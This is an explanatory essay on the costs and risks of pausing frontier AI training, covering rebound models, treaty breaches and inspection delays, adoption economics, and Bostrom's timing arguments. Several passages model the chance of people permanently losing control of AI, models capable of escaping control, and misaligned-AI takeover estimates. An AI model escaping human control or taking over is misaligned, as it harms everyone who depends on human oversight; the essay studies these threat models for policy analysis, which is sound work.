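Historical evidence isn't enough to determine the size of the rebound, so economists have tried to calculate it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a single AI company during what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period. This period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, it lasts 18 months. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company uses half of it to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

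Suppose the lab starts with 1,000 chips, uses half of them for capability research, and doubles its total every six months. If it delays that research for a year, it will have 4,000 chips when it starts. It will still need only 500 to repeat the first day of its original schedule, or one eighth of the total. That fraction is the same on every later day. For example, eighteen months into the original schedule, the lab would have had 8,000 chips and used 4,000 of them for the research. With the one-year delay, it will have 32,000 chips at that stage, and 4,000 is again one eighth.

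Let K(u) be the lab's computing power u months into its original path. A year later it has 4K(u). It needs ½K(u) for research, which is one eighth of that total. The lab can therefore reach every milestone exactly a year late while freeing seven eighths of its computing power for safety research and customers.

The fraction depends on how fast the chips accumulate. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the lab would need one fifth.

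Gan calls this a replay. The catch-up share is 0 only because the lab chooses not to use its extra chips for capability research, or because a regulator prevents it from doing so. If the lab goes back to using half its computing power for that research, it moves faster than before. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. Under that assumption, the model's equations give the following results for a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period.

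| Share of computing power spent on capability research after the pause | Delay to the final milestone | Catch-up share |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 12 months | 0 |
| One quarter | 8.4 months | 0.30 |
| One half, as before the pause | 5.2 months | 0.56 |
| All of it | 2.6 months | 0.78 |

So the catch-up share is partly a policy choice. A government could replace a training pause with a research compute cap of one eighth, and in this model there would be no rebound. But the cap would have to hold under pressure to catch up, and the lab would own enough chips to break it. The model also assumes that the lab accumulates chips at the same rate regardless of how it is allowed to use them.

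### Lower risk with nothing learned

In Gan's scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A year's pause at the very start lowers this to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything about safety during that year. This is unexpected, because such a pause adds state hazard and removes none of the steps.

Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, when the models are most capable. The model at the start is fairly safe, so keeping it for another year adds little danger. When the lab resumes, it has four times as many chips and completes the second half of the climb in capability in about nine weeks instead of nearly 13. It therefore spends less time with models that could escape control but are not yet at the final level.

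Gan adds up the monthly hazards to compare the two effects. A total hazard of H gives a probability of disaster of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a total of 1.386. Waiting a year with the first model adds 0.028 to this total, and passing through the later levels faster subtracts 0.201. The new total is 1.213, which gives a probability of about 70%.

Starting a pause later hardly changes how much risk it removes, but steeply increases the risk it adds, because the lab is holding a more dangerous model while it waits. For a one-year pause, the two amounts are equal if it begins 12.8 months into the takeoff period. A one-year pause that begins later raises overall risk if nobody learns anything from it.

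This turning point depends on how much of the danger comes late and how quickly the lab can make up time, not on whether the overall risk is 75%. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety has put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%. Scaling every hazard down by the same factor shrinks the harm and the benefit of waiting in proportion, so they still balance at month 12.8.

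The result depends on two questionable assumptions. First, Gan counts danger only until the final milestone, which assumes that people are safe once it is reached under control. If the finished AI remained dangerous, reaching it sooner would bring that danger forward. Second, Gan assumes that step hazard, the hazard from advancing, rises only in proportion to speed. If a lab advances twice as fast, its monthly step hazard doubles but lasts half as long, so moving faster does not increase the total.

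### If haste itself is dangerous

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops the second assumption and lets the hazard of developing new technology rise with some power of the speed of development. If the power is 1, as in Gan's model, speed makes no difference to the total hazard. Going faster lowers the total if the power is less than 1 and raises it if the power is more than 1. With a power of 2, for example, a lab that doubles its speed faces four times the monthly hazard for half as long, so the total doubles.

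That is enough to reverse Gan's result. If step hazard rises with the square of speed and the rest of the scenario stays the same, the early one-year pause raises the probability of disaster from 75% to about 78%. The lab still saves time at the dangerous levels, but the added risk from moving faster outweighs that benefit. This is a mathematical version of the usual worry about a compute overhang, and Gan acknowledges that the early-pause result could fail for this reason.

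Nobody has measured the right power for AI. It could be below 1 if one safety measure protected against many new models at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many risky biological experiments are under way. The power could be above 1 if people needed a fixed time to understand each model. An evaluation team that needs six weeks per model can keep up with a new one every two months but not every month, and during a rebound it would approve models it had barely examined. A power above 1 seems more likely if a pause ends suddenly, since developers can buy chips faster than they can train evaluators.

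Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more broadly against slowing technology at all. If danger comes from having a certain level of technology, the world is safest when it gets through the dangerous levels quickly. They also argue that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. In one example, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% and rising, and civilization has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A ten-year leap forward raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points because it skips ten years of exposure. The newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

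This is a good reason not to stop technology forever, but it applies much less to a pause in training AI. The argument holds only if the world eventually becomes safe and governments make roughly sensible choices between safety and consumption. It also concerns speeding up all technology together, whereas a training pause holds back one technology while work on vaccines, computer security and the study of existing models continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that it may be safer to speed up some technologies and slow down others.

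### How the clock runs on an agreement

The discussion so far has assumed that the lab keeps to its pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines what happens if two countries agree to stop and one of them secretly starts again.

The leading country is six months ahead of the follower. If the leader alone halts development, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, it runs out of these ideas and has to rely on its own slower research.

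If both countries halt, the gap between their models stays the same, but computing power keeps growing in both. A follower that breaks the agreement later starts from the model it had when the pause began, but with more chips. If both countries comply for two years first, the time it needs to match the leader's paused models falls from 12 months to less than six, and it falls much further if the follower has as much computing power as the leader.

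| Years of compliance before the breach | Months to draw level, follower with less computing power | Months to draw level, follower with equal computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 1.2 |

Inspectors who are quick enough at the start of a pause can therefore become too slow later, even if they work at the same speed. If they take ten months to discover a breach by the follower, the leader can still respond in time to one at the start, but after a year of compliance the follower will have overtaken the leader by the time they report it.

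More inspection can make up for the lost time, but it costs money, and governments will spend only a limited amount on it. In Gan's main example, the agreement is worth its cost to both countries for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost means the agreement never starts. If both countries also do the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, because keeping the agreement becomes more valuable. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, so it would need inspection to become much cheaper or the benefits of cooperating to grow.

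Gan counts a breach as successful even if the follower's lead is only temporary. In the main scenario, a follower that breaks the agreement at the start passes the leader's frozen model, but the leader restarts and still finishes the takeoff period first. The breach benefits the follower only if the follower can use that lead to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centers.

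The parameters in both of Gan's papers are judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the follower's lag come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan chose the growth of computing power and its effect on research speed, and says that no evidence guides the values that the two governments place on survival and control. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore too uncertain to use in planning a treaty. The direction of the effect is much more secure, because it depends only on chips accumulating and on more chips making research faster. Doubling the length of the takeoff period hardly changes the date, but halving computing power's doubling time brings it forward to month 10.9. Governments that want an agreement to last therefore have good reason to limit chips as well as training.

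### How much delay the 2026 measures would buy

The AI Futures Project applied its own model to the measures Anthropic adopted or proposed in November 2026. Lifland reports how far the waiting periods would delay the group's two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
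| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide ranges. Lifland generously assumes that the longer waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimate for 14 days assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the takeoff period, although the company has adopted it only as an experiment.

The six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The company therefore recovers about 94% of the 42 days, a catch-up share close to 1. This is weak evidence of how much progress would catch up after a broader pause, because Anthropic's researchers keep working throughout the six weeks and most of the progress is never lost.

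A two-week waiting period delays progress more than a six-week pause because it applies to every new model. Each time a stronger model appears, researchers have to keep using the previous one for two weeks, so they produce the next one later, and the delays add up. A cap on research compute also acts continuously, which helps explain why Larsen and Dean expect theirs to delay progress by about a year.

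Longer delays can increase the risk of disaster. Gan compares rules that each use up a year of the leader's advantage, assuming that safety research achieves nothing. A cap that leaves 7.7% of computing power for capability research raises the probability of disaster by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every level. Making researchers use models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule slows the lab most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. No one has proposed a waiting period nearly that long.

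If safety research is productive, the cap does much better than the lag. Across Gan's ten sets of assumptions about how that research works, a cap combined with a minimum share for safety lowers the probability of disaster by 15–71 percentage points, while the lag's effect ranges from a 12-point increase to a 36-point decrease. The AI Futures Project estimates only the time gained, so its figures can't be used to judge which measure is safer.

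The measures also differ in what remains when they end. A release pause leaves few unused chips or methods, because the developer keeps using both, but it widens the gap between private and public models. A research compute cap helps clear the backlog but leaves the company with chips it could return to research.

| Measure | Deployment backlog | Stored compute | Unused methods |
|---|---|---|---|
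| Training pause | Shrinks as users catch up with existing models | Grows, unless construction of chips and data centers also stops | Grow if research continues, especially methods that need a large training run |
| Release pause | Grows, as private models pull ahead of public ones | Changes little, because developers keep using their chips | Change little inside the company, but outsiders may fall behind |
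| Research compute cap | Grows more slowly, or shrinks as customers get more computing power | Grows, in the form of chips that serve customers and could return to research | Grow somewhat, as ideas that need large experiments wait for chips |
| Waiting period | Grows more slowly, or shrinks, because customers can use the new model at once | Changes little, because research continues with older models | Change little at first, but the new model may find many when the wait ends |

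## What a pause would cost when adoption is slow

Slow adoption delays most of the loss from a pause but reduces it by much less than people tend to assume. Most of the loss comes a decade or more after the pause ends, when firms would otherwise have been making full use of the models it delayed.

### A two-year delay to a trillion-dollar technology

Suppose the next generation of models would eventually add $1 trillion a year to the economy, on top of what today's models add. Firms adopt these models along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. The annual gain reaches half its full size after 15 years, and takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its full size. A training pause delays the whole process by two years.

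The logistic function, the usual formula for such a curve, fits these figures if the economy gets 1/(1 + 27e^(−0.22t)) of the full gain after t years. The share is 3.6% on the day the models appear and 5.4% two years later. During the two-year pause itself, the economy therefore goes without an average of 4.4% of $1 trillion a year, or about $0.09 trillion in total.

From then on, the economy is two years behind where it would otherwise have been. Its total loss up to any date equals what the models would have produced without the pause in the two years before that date. The loss is about $0.4 trillion ten years after the pause began and $1.4 trillion after twenty. Once adoption is complete, the two missing years are worth $1 trillion each, so the loss settles at $2 trillion. On a graph, this final loss is the area between the curve and a copy of it moved two years to the right. That area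 equals the curve's final height times two years, whatever the curve's shape.

The largest annual loss comes about 16 years after the pause begins, when output is some $110 billion lower than it would have been without the pause. By then the pause has been over for 14 years, and hardly anyone would connect the loss to it.

Economists usually value later gains less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 3%, a dollar next year is worth about 97 cents today, and all the future gains from these models are worth about $21.7 trillion today. The pause delays all of those gains by two years, which lowers their total value by 5.8%, or about $1.3 trillion.

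| Speed of adoption | Lost during the pause | Lost in the end | Lost in the end, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | $2.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| Half after 5 years | $0.14 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Half after 15 years | $0.09 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Compared with immediate adoption, a 15-year lag cuts the loss during the pause by more than 95% but the discounted total loss by only about a third. At a discount rate of 8%, it would cut the total by nearly two-thirds. A higher rate makes the reduction larger because the lag delays much of the loss until the 2040s.

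These figures are based on the assumption that every firm is like the hospital that can introduce any number of tools at once. Some firms are more like the hospital working through a list, and a pause would cost them little. So $2 trillion is probably too high an estimate of the loss for a generation of models worth $1 trillion a year.

### What catching up saves

The loss also shrinks if developers recover some of the missed progress. With a catch-up share of one half, later models arrive one year late instead of two, and the loss halves. But the recovered year of progress arrives in a burst, which is assumed in the table to take place in the first six months after the pause.

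| Catch-up share | Delay to later models | Eventual loss per generation | Loss discounted at 3% | Progress made in the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | $2 trillion | $1.3 trillion | 6 months' worth |
| 0.5 | 1 year | $1 trillion | $0.6 trillion | 18 months' worth |
| 1 | None | None | None | 30 months' worth |

A pause has the lowest economic cost if AI progress fully catches up afterward, but its end is then also the most abrupt. The economy loses nothing on later models, but AI advances at five times its normal pace for half a year. Supporters of a pause therefore can't promise both that progress will soon return to its old path and that it will do so gradually.

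Even if AI development fully catches up after a pause, models due early in the pause still arrive almost two years late, because nobody may train them before it ends.

Governments could soften the burst of progress after a pause by spreading the recovery of one lost year over five. Developers would then make six years of progress in five, only 1.2 times the usual pace. Models that appeared during those years would arrive half a year later, on average, than after a sudden rebound. In this example, that delay would cost about half a trillion dollars per generation before discounting.

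### Waiting for a better model

A pause might also speed up the adoption of existing models, because firms would have less reason to wait for better ones. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that people often put off buying a new technology because they expect a better version soon. Weiss tested this argument against firms' decisions in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (1994) and found support for it.

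Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose a firm can install today's model for $1.2 million and save $1 million a year for two years. Next year's model, installed for the same price, would save $3 million in the second year, but a system installed today could capture only a quarter of that improvement without an expensive rebuild. If the firm buys now, it saves $1 million in the first year and $1.5 million in the second, for a profit of $1.3 million. If it waits, it saves $3 million in the second year, for a profit of $1.8 million, so it does better by waiting.

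During a pause, the firm has no better model to wait for. Waiting a year would leave it only one year to earn back its $1.2 million, so it buys at once and makes $0.8 million. The pause brings adoption forward by a year but leaves the firm $1 million poorer over the two years than it would have been without a pause. A surge in adoption during a pause would therefore be poor evidence that the pause was harmless.

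A firm has less reason to wait if its installed system can easily take on new models. In this example, a firm that could capture more than half of the improvement that way would buy immediately even without a pause. Chatbot subscriptions are easy to upgrade because the new model usually appears in the same window as the old one. Firms that have to rebuild their software and retrain their staff around a particular model should have the strongest incentive to wait, and much of the unused value probably lies in those cases.

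Tewari adds a third option, a small trial. A trial earns little, but a firm can use it to learn which of its data are usable and which cases need a human decision, knowledge that remains useful when the model changes. Fast progress can therefore lead to many trials and few full commitments. Similarly, the Census Bureau found that most firms with AI use it in only a few business functions, though this may also be because AI isn't much use in the others.

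There is little direct evidence that firms are waiting for better AI. Tewari's paper is purely theoretical, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. The paper cites research by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that companies whose staff were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after the launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. The researchers interpret this as waiting, but a company might also invest less because it expects AI to ruin its business, and a pause would affect that company quite differently. American firms also kept adopting AI through a year of very rapid progress, so the prospect of better models hasn't stopped them from starting.

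Even a modest speed-up in adoption could matter. The gain from earlier adoption is calculated the same way as the loss from a delay. If the unused abilities of existing models are worth about $4 trillion a year to the United States, in line with the rough estimate of 15% of output, adopting them six months sooner would eventually gain $2 trillion, enough to cancel the loss in the worked example. But nobody has shown that a pause would bring adoption forward by six months, and a new generation of models might be worth far more than $1 trillion a year.

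The end date of a pause also matters. In the last months before it, a firm that expected a burst of progress afterward would have even more reason to delay adopting AI than it does now.

### Lenders and customers lose first

Companies borrowed heavily in 2026 to build data centers for AI, and loans come due long before most of the economy has adopted a new model. In the worked example, the new models would produce about $314 billion of value in their first five years. With a two-year pause, they would produce only about $149 billion by the same date. The $165 billion difference is small for a large economy, but it is more than half of the value expected over the term of a five-year loan that depends on those models' success.

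AI companies collect only part of that value, so their finances would be tight even without a pause. How many borrowers would default if development paused depends on how much of their debt they planned to repay with revenue from models not yet built, and outsiders mostly don't know that amount.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists recession among the ways a pause could go wrong, and worries that people would then fight harder over limited resources. A recession is plausible if losses on data centers spread to other borrowers. But the buildings and chips would survive a default, and a new owner who bought them cheaply could offer AI at a lower price. The financial cost would also depend on how much notice lenders had. With a year's notice, companies could cancel projects before borrowing for them, but a pause imposed after an accident would come when they were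 already halfway through construction.

Customers can lose early too, if a pause diverts computing power from them. In one policy Gan models, the company puts all its spare computing power into safety research. Customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of the value over five years, because computing power grows so quickly in the model. The smallest loss under any policy of this kind is about 4%. A training pause that left customers' share of the chips alone would avoid this particular loss.

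### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

The worked example assumes a valuable but fairly ordinary technology. Estimates of a pause's cost are much larger if the delayed models could do the work of people. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps human workers. In "Agent World", it can replace them, copy itself and do research that produces further growth.

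Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions about computing power, investment and the abilities of AI agents. Agent World grows by an average of 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large.

A few simulations with explosive growth raise that average considerably. Twenty years of growth at 5.8% instead of 2.0% would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large. At Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6%, the ratio is about 1.7. In 2% of the simulations, Agent World grows more slowly because its agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

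The report also estimates the gain if agents become able to copy themselves a year sooner. The median gain through 2045, discounted at 8%, is 0.6 times a year's GDP, which Sytsma converts to about 5% of GDP, or $1.4 trillion, for each month. A two-year delay would then cost about $34 trillion, roughly 50 times the loss in the worked example at the same discount rate. The estimated gain from a single year ranges widely, from 0.2 times GDP at the 5th percentile to 3.8 times at the 95th.

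Sytsma's formula adds up all the growth in output from around the date when agents can copy themselves, including growth that would have happened anyway. An economy that grew at 2% a year without agents would score about 0.2 on this formula, so perhaps a third of the median estimate is ordinary growth.

The larger problem for judging a pause is that the model leaves out slow adoption. It assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for human workers and that the workers they replace move smoothly into other jobs, which Sytsma acknowledges may overstate the gains. The calculation also covers only the years to 2045, so if firms took 15 years to adapt to agents, it would miss most of the benefits and therefore most of the cost of a delay. RAND's figures are best read as the economic cost of delaying a technology that transforms the economy almost as soon as it exists.

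Even so, they don't settle the case against a pause. Sytsma assumes that developers have already made the agents safe, and calls the resulting bar for restricting AI relatively modest. The report's figures imply that 20 years of output in Tool World are worth about 12 times a year's GDP today. A two-year delay costs 1.2 times a year's GDP, so it would be worth the price if it lowered the chance of losing all that output by around ten percentage points. This calculation counts only money, so anyone who also values the lives at risk would accept a smaller reduction.

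### Counting the delay in lives

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, measures the harm of delay in deaths. He expects superintelligence to cure most diseases and reverse aging if it goes well. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 124 million would die during a two-year delay.

Slow adoption would not reduce this number. If the cures took 15 years to reach everyone, a two-year pause would still make each person wait two years longer, and roughly as many people would die during the extra wait, though they would be different people. Discounting future lives is much harder to defend than discounting future money.

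Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With aging cured, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the cure for aging, and would fall to about 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

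A pause is a choice about timing, so Bostrom's second model is more relevant. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research shrinks it, m₀ is the current death rate of 2.5% a year, and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The formula gives these results:

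| Risk of catastrophe today | Share of the risk that each year of research removes | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None |
| 20% | 1% | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 50% | 2 years 7 months |
| 20% | 90% | 1 year 3 months |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years 4 months |

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the product of people's chance of dying that year and the chance that a launch would succeed. When the risk is 20%, that threshold is about two percentage points. On these assumptions, anyone who thinks the risk is 20% and that a year of safety work would halve it should want a delay of more than two years. Bostrom's reputation for having turned against caution is therefore only partly deserved.

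Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of living for centuries by more than it reduces the value of surviving the next decade. At a 3% discount rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about two years and eight months. If life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

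Bostrom cares more about when a pause happens than how long it lasts. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to test, so he would move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His plan is closer to a release pause than a training pause, so it suits someone who thinks developers can keep the finished system under control.

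### Replies to Bostrom

The main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, so his calculation gives no weight to the people who would never be born if everyone died. His own work from 2003 supports this objection. It showed that if future generations count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of extinction. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* takes the other side, disputing the idea that the link to extinction puts AI beyond the ordinary tools of policy analysis.

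Others accept the focus on living people but say Bostrom misdescribes what those people want. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, critics point out that people also want their children to live happily and the world to go on. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and one critic answers that here a social planner decides on the operation without considering the patient's preferences.

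In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes a similar point about consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

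Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also be read as the expected share of people who die. Under the first model, killing 97% of humanity today so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years (3% of 1,400). Hardly anyone would accept that trade, so average life expectancy is a poor guide to what is permissible, even for someone who cares only about people alive now.

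Bostrom replied on LessWrong that he doesn't endorse this moral view as a whole, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one, so its implications are worth knowing. He adds that governments talk about the future but spend much more on current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. That is a fair description, but a government that spends little on the distant future may still care a great deal about whether humanity survives.

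Critics also question whether superintelligence is the only route to longer lives. One argues that the main calculation should include the chance of progress in biotechnology over the next 20 to 40 years, whereas Bostrom treats a fall in the death rate as a side case. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, and hopes AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If existing models can do that, people could use them during a training pause to save some of those 124 million lives, and the delay would lead to fewer deaths than his figures suggest.

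## Whether using existing models during a pause lowers risk

A training pause stops the development of new models but not the spread of existing ones. By the time development resumed, hospitals, banks and tax offices would be using AI for more of their work. They would have had time to learn what goes wrong, but failures would also do them more harm.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of use. A pause would hold capability fixed while use kept growing. If the hours people spent using AI doubled during a pause, adaptation would have to halve the harm per hour to keep total harm the same.

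### Learning from models that stay the same

Institutions learn a lot from failures. A hospital that lets AI draft discharge letters may discover after 5,000 letters that the model confuses two drugs with similar names, and add a check for that error. If the vendor replaces the model every few months, the hospital can't easily tell whether it still needs that check or needs a different one.

Insurers have the same difficulty because they set prices from past claims, and a claim may arrive years after the mistake that caused it. Claims for mistakes made during a two-year pause would concern models that people were still using. Courts and legislatures are even slower than insurers. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a slow-moving character in *The Lord of the Rings*.

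During a pause, safety researchers could spend a year studying how one model works, and others could check their results before the model was obsolete. Outside researchers would probably benefit most, since they often get access late.

None of this happens automatically. If hospitals settle their cases quietly, other hospitals learn nothing from them, however long the pause lasts.

### Time to prepare

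In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of reproducing any particular capability falls quickly. Toner notes that a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. A permanent ban on dangerous capabilities would therefore need increasing surveillance and become less effective over time.

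Toner would use the buffer to strengthen society's defenses. Governments could help power companies rework their security, encourage developers to build new abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also wants to lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of dangerous abilities for a limited time and forecasting them earlier.

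A training pause does little to lengthen the buffer for abilities that frontier models already have, because other developers can keep copying them, but it can help with the next ability. For example, a hospital might need 18 months to replace its oldest computers. If a frontier model due in January can break into them, and attackers have an equivalent model six months later, a hospital that starts in January will finish a year too late. A two-year pause would give it 30 months from the same date, but only if it starts right away, when no existing model can carry out the attack. If it waits for the new model to appear, it again has six months at most.

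A pause may shorten the warning before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, because it also lets slower developers catch up. If open-weight models have reached the frontier when development resumes, one of them could be the first to have the new ability, and anyone could download it that day. The danger would arrive later than it would have without the pause, but with no warning. Governments could prevent this by requiring a delay before anyone openly releases a model with a dangerous new ability.

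Defenders can also use existing models to repair software, and a pause gives them a chance to finish. In a hypothetical case, today's models can find 1,000 flaws in a company's software, the company repairs 50 a month, and a new model every six months finds another 300. Each new model then brings the backlog back to 1,000, whereas a 20-month pause would let the company clear it.

The outcome depends on the catch-up share. If the first model after a two-year pause is one ordinary step ahead, it finds 300 flaws. If developers recover all the missed progress at once, it finds 1,200, and the company is worse off than it would be without a pause, because its repair team had nothing to do for the last four months of the pause.

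### What grows during a pause

State hazard continues as long as people use existing models, and Gan's results show that a late pause can raise total risk if people learn nothing during it. Wider use can also make each month more dangerous, because it connects AI to more systems that a mistake or an attacker can reach.

Organizations also come to depend on the models they use. A tax office that has used AI to check returns for two years may no longer employ the people who used to check them. If it then learns that the model misses a common kind of fraud, it can't simply switch the model off.

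The connections built between AI and other systems during a pause may be a bigger problem. A hospital might spend two years linking a well-understood model to its drug-ordering system. When development resumes, the vendor could replace that model overnight with a stronger one that nobody understands as well. Part of the protection that *AI as Normal Technology* expects from slow adoption would be gone, because the hospital would already have done the slow work of connecting AI to its systems. Regulators could preserve some of that protection by requiring fresh approval for each new model in a critical system.

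Existing models can also help someone break the pause. *AI breakout time* argues that each new frontier model speeds up the development of its successor, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. Pausing at a higher capability level therefore leaves inspectors less time to catch someone cheating. This favors pausing early, although pausing later would let people learn from more capable models.

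### Why gradual adoption can be best

Economists have studied the closely related question of how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how people discover the harm.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities. They assume that time alone reveals whether a disaster is coming, so each year without one makes it less likely, however few industries have adopted the technology.

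Under these assumptions, an industry should adopt the technology only when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it has about a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, and half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. Multiplying the three gives a risk of about 0.5% a year that a disaster arrives and an industry can't switch back.

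Even this small risk matters because the loss would be permanent. At the paper's discount and growth rates, losing an industry's output forever is as bad as losing 50 years of it at today's level. The expected loss is therefore 0.5% of 50 years' output, or a quarter of a year's output, even for an industry where the damage would only cancel out what the new technology produces. At the outset, the new technology would have to be 25% more productive than the old one to justify adoption in that industry, but this threshold falls as years pass without a disaster. The new technology starts out no better than the old one and gains 0.6% a year on it, so this industry adopts it after about 18 years, while the most dangerous industries take about 40.

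If the new technology gains on the old one by 1.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress makes the possible damage grow faster. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison. Faster progress therefore justifies slower adoption, but only when the damage would exceed the benefits. For smaller harms, it justifies faster adoption.

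The model is weaker support for a training pause than it may seem. It is about slowing adoption while the technology keeps improving, whereas a training pause stops improvement while adoption continues. A pause would also remove one of the model's reasons for slow adoption, because the potential damage would stop growing. Learning in the model is also very slow, as two years without a disaster lower the chance that one is coming only from 20% to 18.4%. Learning much from a short pause would therefore require a better method than waiting to see whether a disaster happens.

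### When use teaches more than waiting

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls learning that needs only time "lab learning". Lab learning works well for drugs and building materials, but less well when people change their behavior in response to the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disrupted schooling and job losses among the harms that are hard to assess before people use AI widely.

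Gans therefore considers the case in which harm shows up only in use, so the chance of noticing it rises with adoption. His model has two periods, and a small two-year example shows how much the answer can change.

A hypothetical AI tool would bring a country $1 billion a year if everyone who could use it did. There is a 25% chance that it would also cause $3 billion of damage a year at that level of use. The benefit and any damage are proportional to adoption, and the second year counts for 90% as much as the first. If people discover the harm through use, the chance of noticing it in the first year equals the share of potential users who have adopted the tool. If the harm becomes apparent with time instead, that chance is 80% regardless of how many people use the tool.

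| How people discover the harm | Can users give up the tool? | Best adoption in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Yes | 100% |
| Through use | No | 78% |
| Through time | Yes | 100% |
| Through time | No | 0% |

If users can't give up the tool, the country has to weigh the first year's gain against the risk of getting stuck with a harmful tool. When a share *x* of users adopts the tool in the first year, the expected gain that year is $0.25*x* billion. If use reveals harm, early adoption also brings an expected benefit of $0.45*x* billion, because the country can stop others from adopting a harmful tool. But early users who can't give it up lose an expected $0.45*x*² billion. The expected net gain is highest when *x* is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 78%. If time reveals the harm, early adoption provides no extra information but still brings an expected $0.25*x* billion in the first year. The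 expected loss from being stuck is larger, at $0.36*x* billion, so the best first-year share is 0%, with adoption waiting until the second year.

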